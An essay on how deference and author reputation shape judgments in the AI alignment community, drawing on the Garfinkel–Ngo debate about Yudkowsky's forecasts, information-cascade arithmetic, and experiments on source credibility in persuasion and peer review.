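Yudkowsky attacked modesty in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Much of the book explains how institutions full of intelligent people can fail. Yudkowsky and some other bloggers criticised the Bank of Japan for keeping too little money in circulation, and a friend replied that the professionals surely knew better. The bank later changed its policy and the economy improved. Yudkowsky argues that the central bankers had held back because loosening policy risked their reputations and would gain them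 little personally if it worked. In another case, standard light boxes didn't help with Yudkowsky's wife's winter depression, so Yudkowsky put together a much brighter set of lamps, which did help.

In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson explains when this reasoning applies. Someone who thinks they have spotted a mispriced share is probably wrong, because many capable people would profit from noticing it first. A blogger who disagrees with a central bank has a better chance of being right, because insiders who know the blogger is right may be unable to act on it. For readers of alignment essays, the value of a name therefore depends on what a field rewards. A name is much more informative if researchers gain standing by being right than if they gain it by publishing what journals like or by alarming people.

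Yudkowsky also argues that people have evidence about their own judgment and shouldn't ignore it. Someone who has studied probability and practised avoiding common errors can expect to do better than someone who hasn't, even though a crank might claim the same. Similarly, people who are awake can know it, even though dreamers don't know that they are dreaming. Yudkowsky adds that identifying the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution.

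Hanson replied in *Why Be Contrarian?*, on Overcoming Bias, that the two halves of the book don't connect. Broken institutions explain why individuals can sometimes beat official advice by acting for themselves, for example by buying index funds, but not how a reader can tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. To do that, the reader must judge better than the experts, not just better than the general public. Hanson found no evidence in the book that knowing about Bayes' rule or cognitive biases makes people judge that well. He noted that people on many sides of many disputes believe they simply care more about the truth.

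Yudkowsky wrote that modesty would deserve serious attention if its advocates went on to accomplish great things. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), Alexander objected that this is the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to avoid disasters. His father came out of every time-share presentation convinced he should buy, and modesty worked each time he didn't. Alexander compared Yudkowsky's advice to a book that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks but comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. It may be good advice for excellent judges, but poor judges will think it is meant for them too.

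Yudkowsky saw this danger and warned careless readers in the book's chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Lewis had looked at people with a reputation for being correct contrarians and thought their bold guesses were right more often than chance but still usually wrong.

Hanson's objection is the most serious for someone deciding what to believe, because Yudkowsky chose his own examples of success, and they don't show how often similar confidence fails. It matters less for someone trying to produce new ideas. Hanson accepts that a person attempting a major advance may do well to assume that their judgment in that subject is better than average. An alignment researcher might therefore work for years on an approach that most colleagues reject while admitting that those colleagues are probably right.

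### Counting the name only once

Lewis allows for this by separating what a person believes "by my lights" from what they believe all things considered. The first, also called an independent impression, is what someone would believe from the arguments alone, leaving out what others think. Lewis says people should usually report their independent impression in public and keep their all-things-considered belief for their own decisions.

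Suppose 100 people skim an essay, their errors are independent, and their scores average 6. That average has a typical error of only 0.2, so the best estimate is about 6.0 whether or not the author is well known. But if each person adjusts for the name before publishing a score, the formula gives an average of 6.6 for a well-known author and 4.7 for the other. The second author's essay is then underrated by more than a point, even though each reader's adjustment was correct as a private estimate.

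A commenter on Lewis's essay reported a similar result from unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. Each person announces a mixture of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they rely on the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight.

A single reader can also count a name twice. If they excuse the gap in the fourth step because they trust the author, they may rate the essay 7 instead of 6. Adjusting for the author's record then brings the estimate to 7.0, when it should have been 6.6. To avoid this, the forum post *Modesty and diversity* suggests that users read, vote and comment without seeing usernames or vote counts, and only then reveal the names and use them to decide what to believe. It provides browser add-ons that hide both on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

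## The view that deference has distorted the field

"Death with Dignity" set off a big reaction in 2022 among people who worry about AI, although it contained no significant new arguments. Garfinkel doubted that a similar post by anyone other than Yudkowsky would have had nearly as much effect. He thought many readers were responding to Yudkowsky's belief that everyone would die.

Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after that post appeared, and published it in June 2022. He wanted people to keep reading Yudkowsky's arguments but to stop giving Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against it.

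Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone, while Garfinkel put the existential risk from it this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high. If people adopt too high a figure, they may neglect other dangers, become anxious and alienated, or seem like a cult to outsiders. A month earlier, Jotto999 had discussed some of the same issues in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), which drew 112 comments on LessWrong.

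### Six examples from Yudkowsky's record

Two of Garfinkel's examples are forecasts that clearly failed. In an essay last updated in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and thought it was virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also began designing a programming language for this AI, called Flare, and promised in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

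The next example is the FOOM debate of 2008, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find deep insights and write an AI that can improve its own code, without needing much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel judges that the following decade favoured Hanson, because huge amounts of computation and data proved central to progress. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

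Two more examples concern the strength of arguments. Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. According to Garfinkel, the case for doom still had large gaps at that time and relied on a very sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave prominence to "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that anyone with consistent enough preferences acts as if maximising some measure of value. Garfinkel was convinced by the objection, raised by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and others, that the theorem implies little about how real AI systems will behave, but he did not know how many researchers agreed.

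Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky had disowned all his work from before 2003, but mainly because he had overlooked in it how hard and important alignment was.

Garfinkel's six examples of Yudkowsky's forecasting errors are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The two clear failures date from Yudkowsky's early twenties or before, and a reader who finds his later arguments sound won't count the other four as errors. Anyone who publishes bold forecasts for two decades will also get some wrong. Garfinkel defended using old examples on the grounds that forecasts about distant technologies take a long time to fail. A fairer test would score all of Yudkowsky's forecasts against what other people were saying at the time. One LessWrong commenter gave him great credit for expecting human-level AI within a lifetime when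 nearly every academic expert ignored or ridiculed the idea.

### Good ideas and overconfident probabilities

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, downvoted the essay and explained why in the comments. He thought that people without a mixed record mostly have no record, because they never made big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that very few people could have come up with the early arguments for AI risk, and that doing so looks easier in hindsight than it was.

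Ngo accepted that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident. He still thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. He argued that deference on big questions about the future is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine each one.

Garfinkel replied that being unusually innovative does not make someone's probability estimates unusually reliable. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously, and the remaining dispute was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

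Ngo doubted that such differences change many decisions. Shah thought they could change decisions enormously, and gave the example of a funder choosing whether to fund work on AI or pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, pandemic work keeps more than half its value.

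Ngo answered that nobody should adopt the 99.99%, and that readers should correct Yudkowsky's worldview for overconfidence and then give it partial weight. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are right, and Yudkowsky puts the probability of that at 90% and Ngo at 10%. A reader might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it a weight of 0.3, and give Ngo's figure a weight of 0.7. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is only twice Ngo's own estimate.

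Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness, because it meant no project could be worth more than about ten times what its critics think. He eventually restated Ngo's position as a procedure in which you choose a panel of thinkers, weight each one, and divide resources among the policies they recommend. Ngo accepted this with some changes and admitted that his earlier arguments had been messy. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter a lot, since cutting one person's from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the money.

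A month later Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gave a better argument against borrowing probabilities one at a time. In the example, one adviser thinks you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another thinks you will probably be rejected but would love it there. If "probably" means 90%, each adviser puts the chance that you get in and enjoy it at 9%. Averaging their answers to each question gives a 50% chance of admission and a 50% chance of enjoying it, and so a 25% chance of both, which is far higher than either adviser's estimate. A reader who takes one researcher's view of how soon AI will arrive and another's view of how hard it will be to align could make the same mistake.

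Much of this disagreement arises because people use an author's reputation for different purposes. Someone looking for a research problem can learn a lot from an overconfident but original thinker, since a good idea is worth studying even if its author exaggerates the odds. Ngo's argument is much less useful to someone who has just read "Death with Dignity" and wants to know how frightened to be.

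### What Garfinkel withdrew

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he had not properly supported his main claim. He had not worked out how much weight to give Yudkowsky's failures relative to Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He said he should either have defended the conclusion explicitly or offered the examples only as some evidence about reliability.

He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote about this, he used the cases that came to mind first. Comments by Shah and others had shown him a more charitable reading of the coherence arguments, and he thought he might drop that example.

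Garfinkel stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay, but Garfinkel thought it very unusual for a young person to conclude that a technology would soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also maintained that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

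He also still believed that deference to Yudkowsky influenced many people, and cited the reaction to "Death with Dignity". That reaction is suggestive, because readers learned more from the post about Yudkowsky's beliefs than about new arguments. But nobody published the same post under another name for comparison, and some readers may have been responding to how well it was written.

### Whom people followed on timelines

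*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. The survey gives some idea of whom people deferred to, although it did not cover the risk of catastrophe.

The two commonest answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came a group of four:

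- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher
- Yudkowsky
- Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy

Each of these was in turn about twice as common as anyone lower on the list. The overall pattern was the same when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

The organisers thought some of these people's views depended on the same assumptions, so they also grouped the answers. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, along with Cotra's 2020 report on timelines. They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in a second cluster and Kokotajlo in a third by himself.

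These answers support a general worry about deference to a few prominent people better than they support Garfinkel's worry about Yudkowsky, who came well behind Cotra. But the respondents chose to take part and may not resemble other forum users. The organisers also did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each person they listed.

The large number of people who said they followed their own judgment is hard to interpret. The organisers noted that respondents may have distinguished deference from an independent impression in different ways. Someone who has read Cotra's report, checked two of its assumptions and accepted the rest could honestly answer either "Cotra" or "myself". Having one's own view also carries prestige in this community, and one commenter suggested that the survey might show whom people *claim* to defer to. Another suspected that some of the less often named people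 were themselves deferring to someone in one of the main clusters.

### How a few opinions come to look like many

Deference can leave a whole field mistaken even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether an essay's conclusion is true. Each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier researchers' verdicts but not the impressions behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, researchers go with their own impression.

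If the first two researchers say yes, a third whose own impression is no should still say yes, because two impressions outweigh one. The third verdict therefore gives the fourth researcher no new information, so the fourth and everyone after should also say yes. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements and many apparent opinions rest on few independent ones.

A hundred unanimous verdicts produced in this way provide only as much evidence as two private impressions. They are right with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. If all hundred people had announced their private impressions, the majority would have been right more than 99.99% of the time. Yet the hundredth researcher has good reason to copy, because their own impression is right only 70% of the time. Someone who reads more carefully, and is right 90% of the time, should trust their own reading over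 the hundred verdicts.

Alignment researchers usually give reasons as well as verdicts, which makes a pure cascade unlikely. But probabilities of doom and dates for advanced AI often circulate without the reasons behind them, and partial copying is enough to cause trouble. Suppose n people estimate something with equally large typical errors, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of one person's estimate. With independent errors it would be 1/n times as large, so the group is worth this many independent people:

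n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | Ten people count as | A hundred people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However large a group is, its effective size never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between its members' views. Consulting different groups is therefore more useful than consulting more members of one. Suppose ten people belong to two organisations of five, with correlations of 0.8 within each organisation and 0.1 between them. Together they count as 2.1 independent people, but one person from each organisation would count as 1.8.

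The formula is about shared errors, but people can also agree because they are all close to the truth. Nobody can yet observe the errors in forecasts of catastrophe, so any value of r is a guess, though the survey's clusters give some reason to think r is well above zero.

Deference can also give one person's opinion far more influence than anyone intended. Suppose a famous forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 80%, and nine other researchers would each say 20% from the arguments alone. The average of the ten is 26%. If each of the nine moves halfway towards the forecaster's estimate before speaking, they all say 50%, and a newcomer who averages the ten public estimates gets 53%. The forecaster's opinion has more than half the weight in that average, although the newcomer thinks it has a tenth.

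This complicates Ngo's argument to Garfinkel that the effective altruism community's strong movement towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was much more compelling evidence than anything in the essay. In the example, nine people moved from 20% to 50% without learning anything about AI, so their movement doesn't confirm that the forecaster was right. AI systems did become much more capable during that decade, and some people presumably moved because of what they saw. The community's movement is evidence for Yudkowsky's views only to the extent that it came from such observations or from checking the arguments.

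### Forecasters who follow other forecasters

Even the people at the top of the survey had learned from one another. Cotra's report used comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when somebody could afford it. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on timelines. He later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the numbers he thought were wrong, and getting a median of about 2030. Someone who consulted both would have heard different dates from closely related models, although one commenter thought Kokotajlo overstated Cotra's influence on him.

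Yudkowsky has made a complaint much like Garfinkel's, but about a different source of influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held badly mistaken views about timelines and risk, and that these views had controlled funding. He invited readers to prove him wrong. In the discussion, he said that his earlier published, detailed critique of Cotra's approach had made roughly no difference to Open Philanthropy.

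One reply was that Cotra's report had claimed little confidence, had mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner, and had helped persuade people with even longer timelines to shorten them. Cotra shortened her own timelines two years later. If Yudkowsky is right about the funding, deference may explain only part of the agreement, because people hoping for a grant have another reason to share the funder's views.

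Around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers there and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She said they understood the arguments as well as she did and had much more practical experience with the latest systems. Anyone who still deferred to Cotra on timelines was therefore partly deferring to Greenblatt.

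Cotra had considered deferring to staff at AI companies because she thought they had the most practical experience. But she had found them less rigorous about the conceptual arguments, and some had wrongly predicted human-level AI between 2020 and 2025. She thought their incentives and social surroundings might explain this. Greenblatt doubted that they had the most experience, because most do not spend their time trying to get as much work as possible out of current models.

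In November 2025 Greenblatt directly examined Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he defined the prediction precisely enough to test, described the progress it would require along the way, and gave it a probability of about 6%. Readers can dispute each of these steps, which they could not do if he had only said whether he trusted Anthropic. But he thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo, among others, for comments or discussion, so his estimate was not fully independent of theirs either.

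Some forecasters now also have track records that readers can check. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Cotra came third of 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments. But skill at forecasting near-term developments may not carry over to estimating the chance of catastrophe.

### Saying whom one defers to

One remedy is to admit deference. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) is partly a first-hand account by a researcher called Tsvi, who was working on decision theory in 2016. When people asked why, Tsvi would explain how decision theory might reveal what kinds of AI agents are possible and how to set their values. Tsvi now wishes the answer had been "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", with an interest in the subject and a knowledge of mathematics as further reasons. The original explanation was also true, but it made the choice look more independent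 than it was.

Tsvi thinks many researchers did something similar, and that this led the field to put too much effort into technical work and too little into convincing people not to build dangerous AI. If they had named Yudkowsky, critics could have examined his reasons or checked whether he really held the view. Tsvi sees the same problem in the apparent consensus that human-level AI is less than a decade away, and would like people to say so when their only reason for believing it is that everyone else seems to.

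Another remedy is to report an independent impression, as Lewis recommends. In the earlier example, the newcomer would then hear nine people say 20% and arrive at 26%. One forecaster wrote in 2026 that they usually state probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring, to avoid deference cascades. Taking other experts into account gave them a somewhat later median date. They also found it hard to separate this view from their independent one, which had come from talking to many people.

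Stating independent impressions can make honest people look unreliable because, as Ngo pointed out, these impressions tend to be less accurate than beliefs that already take other people's views into account. If readers judge everyone by the accuracy of their public statements, as Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky, they will favour people who defer before speaking, and will soon be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Readers who want to score a forecaster therefore need to know whether the forecaster's probability was an independent impression or already took other people's views into account.

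Ngo proposes that people combine advice based on different worldviews instead of combining probabilities. Each worldview would have some influence over the decisions that matter most under it. Two funders who disagree about AI could divide a budget without agreeing on a probability, and each would have a reason to develop their own view. But many readers of an alignment essay have no budget to divide and only want to know whether the essay is right.

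People also cannot simply stop deferring. One EA Forum user described seeing no point in forming an opinion, reasoning that everyone with a published timeline was smarter and better informed, and half-joked about rolling a die to choose a forecaster. The user later decided that this had been a way of avoiding the subject and that learning the arguments would not take so long. Still, nobody expects a newcomer to learn machine learning from scratch and build a forecasting model before having any opinion.

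The LessWrong writer Wei Dai thought Tsvi was too quick to accept deference in this case. In Dai's view, nobody can become an expert on everything, but people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied its main strategic questions themselves. Dai had argued at the time that Yudkowsky was making mistakes, such as believing that a small team could win a race to build AI and also make it safe. Dai also held Yudkowsky partly responsible for the deference, because he wrote so confidently and did not explicitly discourage it.

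Tsvi replied that each of those questions could take a career to answer, and that a young person entering the field could not have answered them all. Tsvi had told dozens of newcomers to try less hard to defer, but thought everyone would still have to defer on most questions and could only choose which to investigate first. Dai still wanted to know why so many people had missed mistakes that seemed obvious to him, and wondered whether Yudkowsky's reputation or his confident style was the cause.

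## Does the author's name change how the same text is judged?

Dai's question is hard to answer from Yudkowsky's career because readers encountered his reputation, style and arguments together. Experimenters can separate reputation from the other two by giving different people the same text under different authors' names. Psychologists were doing this with students by the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have more recently done it with referees at a working journal.

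### Articles from trusted and distrusted sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, studied how source credibility, the expertise and trustworthiness that an audience attributes to whoever delivers a message, affects what the audience believes. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and the same version named a trusted source in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The submarine article named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

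The survey had also asked for the students' opinions on the four questions, which were scattered among many unrelated ones. One of the experimenters posed as a guest lecturer to hand out the booklets, so that the students wouldn't connect them with the survey. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away from it. The net movement was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

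The students answered 3.4 out of four factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 3.3 after a distrusted one, so the readers of *Pravda* had understood the article but did not believe it. Students who had not agreed with an article beforehand were also more likely to think its facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source (50%) than when it came from a distrusted one (37%).

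Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, so the net changes from the start were 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, so they no longer had a reason to reject it. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. It has been very hard to reproduce, and some doubt that it exists. The fall for trusted sources is less surprising, since most persuasion wears off.

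An author's name may influence belief for longer in AI alignment than it did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, where the influence faded within weeks. An influence that brief would matter little in a field that has argued about the same essays for more than a decade. But Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources that could have argued either side. They expected no such fading, known as the sleeper effect, when people associate a communicator so closely with a position that they recall one whenever they think of the other. Many alignment researchers could not think about near-certain doom without thinking of Yudkowsky.

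The effect also varied a lot between topics. On submarines, the article moved a net 36% of readers when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and none when it was attributed to *Pravda*. On cinemas, a film gossip columnist whom only 21% of students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. This may be chance, since each group had only about thirty readers, or the students may have thought a gossip columnist would know about films.

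### Readers with something at stake

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested whether the author's name matters less to people whom the question affects. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was considering changes to its policies, then played each of them a recorded argument for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

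The experimenters varied three things. They told half the students that the changes would come the following year, when the students might have to take the exam, and the other half that the changes would come in ten years. They said the recording was based on a report, which they attributed to a class at a local high school for half the students and to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor for the other half. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, with statistics and other data, or eight weak ones. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

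The students then rated the proposal. The figures below are in standard deviations, and 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students rated the proposal about 1.1 higher on average after strong arguments than after weak ones, and only 0.1 higher when it came from the commission. When the exam was ten years off, the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source made a difference of 0.7. Petty and colleagues concluded that there are two routes to persuasion: people who care about a question think through the arguments, while people who don't may rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

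The experiment also gives a small example of good arguments building a reputation, because the students inferred expertise from the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Naming the commission instead of the school class raised the rating less, from 5.7 to 6.8.

Most people who read alignment essays have a great deal at stake, since some of the essays argue that everyone alive may soon be killed. They may still be swayed by bylines. Petty and colleagues thought that people need both the motivation and the ability to weigh arguments, but their experiment varied only the motivation. They had also picked the weak arguments because those mostly provoked objections in a trial run. Any student can see what is wrong with the story about the friend, but an unsupported assumption about what an AI system can tell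 apart is much harder to spot. A frightened reader who can't assess that assumption may rely on the author's name because the answer matters so much.

Later experiments have mostly found that credible sources persuade people more, though not by much. Kumkale and colleagues pooled studies in which people reported their attitudes right after a message. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, they found that a credible source had an advantage of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. At the higher figure, the typical reader of a credible source is more persuaded than about two-thirds of the readers of a less credible one. The advantage varied with how much people already knew and how strongly they felt.

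For health claims, *The effect of source expertise* pools 16 estimates from ten papers and finds an average effect of 0.20, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.39. The individual studies disagreed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one setting. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* covers 18 experiments with 14,188 people. In these, information about the source affected how credible people found a post more than signs of other users' approval did, though people can find a post credible without changing their minds.

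### A Nobel laureate, a novice and no name

Names might affect referees less than students, because referees have a duty to assess the text and usually know the subject. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on referees with a real submission. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper at Chapman University. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, and one of its editors, who was also on the team, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

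In the main comparison, the invitation to review named no author. Reviewers who accepted then received a manuscript that either showed Smith or Inoua as the corresponding author or showed no author. They returned 313 reports, roughly a hundred for each version.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
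| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

These recommendations affect whether a paper is published. In the three years before the experiment, 93% of the papers that the journal sent back for revision after the first round were eventually published. Reviewers with more citations were no less affected by the author's name.

These figures alone don't prove that the reviewers made a mistake, because a small change in how good a paper seems can produce a large change in how many reviewers reject it. If a paper reads as a 6 to reviewers whose typical error is one point, the weighting formula and the averages of 7 and 4 used earlier imply that they should rate it 6.3 under the first name and 5.4 under the second. If 23% would reject it under the first name, about 72% would reject it under the second.

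However, the reviewers' other answers are difficult to justify this way. The journal asked six standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, and reviewers who saw Smith's name answered all six more favourably. A laureate's record may be some evidence about whether the analysis contains an error the reviewer missed, but it is much weaker evidence about a table the reviewer can look at. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one aspect of a person raises people's opinion of everything else about them.

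Credit for an author's name doesn't belong in a referee's report, even if the referee calculates it correctly. If three referees each add credit for the author's Nobel Prize, the editor may mistake their agreement for three independent findings that the paper is good.

The experiment used one paper, and reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it. An author's name can have the most effect when reviewers are this divided. It would probably have mattered less for a proof with an obvious error or a result that everyone recognises as important. The authors' reputations also differed about as much as is possible in academia.

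Huber and colleagues also sent some invitations that named an author. Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The last two figures could easily differ by chance. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript, and their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those for the anonymous manuscript. People who agree to review an unknown author's paper may be unusually favourable towards it.

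### Missing names and scarce attention

The finance reviewers had each agreed to read one paper, whereas members of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers develop the internet's technical standards, had to choose which proposals to read. In the early 2000s they received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each.

A short email announced each proposal. Between 2000 and 2003, the staff who sent these emails often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al.", especially in the rush before a meeting. They did this because they were busy, regardless of the proposal's quality or its authors' standing. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing what happened when "et al." hid a high-status author with what happened when it hid an ordinary one. They counted authors as high-status if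 they had chaired an IETF working group, a position much like editing a journal.

*Status, Quality, and Attention*, published in 2011, concludes that names could explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. This is striking because the names were only weakly concealed. Anyone who opened the proposal could read the missing names on its front page, and publication came only after a long and fairly public review.

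Hiding the names made no difference for proposals that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny than usual. High-status authors also received more attention on the IETF's discussion boards. The most likely explanation is that people opened a proposal because they recognized the author's name. Their comments then gave the author a chance to improve it, and the improved version was more likely to succeed. By publication, the high-status author's proposal might really have been better, as Merton's account of scientific recognition would predict.

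Another possible reason names made no difference to the screened proposals is that working groups had more or less commissioned them, and they had a much higher chance of publication from the start. Readers may have looked at them just as selectively but had less doubt about their quality, so a name would have given them less new information. Under either explanation, names help most when a document arrives unrequested and readers know little else about it.

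Computer science conferences offer weaker evidence. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 of them and finds that people new to a conference contribute a smaller share of its papers when reviewers can see authors' names, after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences that hide names may also differ in ways the comparison misses, such as how hard they try to attract newcomers.

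### Preprints that expose the authors

Two studies from 2026 use the records of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but it lets authors post their papers online beforehand, and a reviewer who has seen the preprint knows who wrote it. After making its decisions, ICLR publishes the authors' names and the reviews for both accepted and rejected papers.

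*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The study began after a software fault in November 2025 revealed the identities of authors and reviewers to each other at several conferences, which led some people to call for fully open review. It sorted the submitting authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige and compared papers that had a preprint online before review began with papers that had none until after the decisions.

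Reviewers rate ICLR papers from 0 to 10. Ratings rose by 0.050 points for each step up in the average tier of a paper's authors when there was no early preprint, and by 0.071 when there was one. From the bottom tier to the top, that is a difference of 0.45 points without a preprint and 0.64 with one. If these figures are taken at face value, about seven-tenths of the advantage of prestigious authors remained when reviewers had no preprint to identify them. Reviewers seem to prefer papers by researchers at leading institutions even without knowing where they came from, and to rate them slightly higher still when they can see the names. This further increase was largest for papers near the borderline.

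Even that extra amount may be too high. Authors who posted early came from more prestigious institutions on average, and they chose which papers to post. If well-known groups post early only when they are confident in a paper, their exposed papers will be better than their hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound. When they used only the first author's institution, the difference between exposed and hidden papers was small enough to be chance. They also cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues of five years of ICLR, which found that posting early had only a small effect on acceptance, and a similar one for authors of high and low reputation.

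When reviewers' scores don't settle whether to accept a paper, a senior organiser called an area chair decides. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined these decisions for the 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 that were closest to the borderline. At the same scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions slightly less often than papers with one. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. It was 3.4 points where a preprint had made the authors identifiable, and 0.2 elsewhere.

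Ibrahim and colleagues tested how easily chance could produce such a gap by shuffling the prestige labels among the papers thousands of times. For 2019 to 2025, shuffled labels gave a gap at least as large about 27% of the time, too often to rule out chance. They then applied the same method, which they had fixed in advance, to 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026. The gap there was 2.8 points, and shuffled labels matched it only about 3% of the time.

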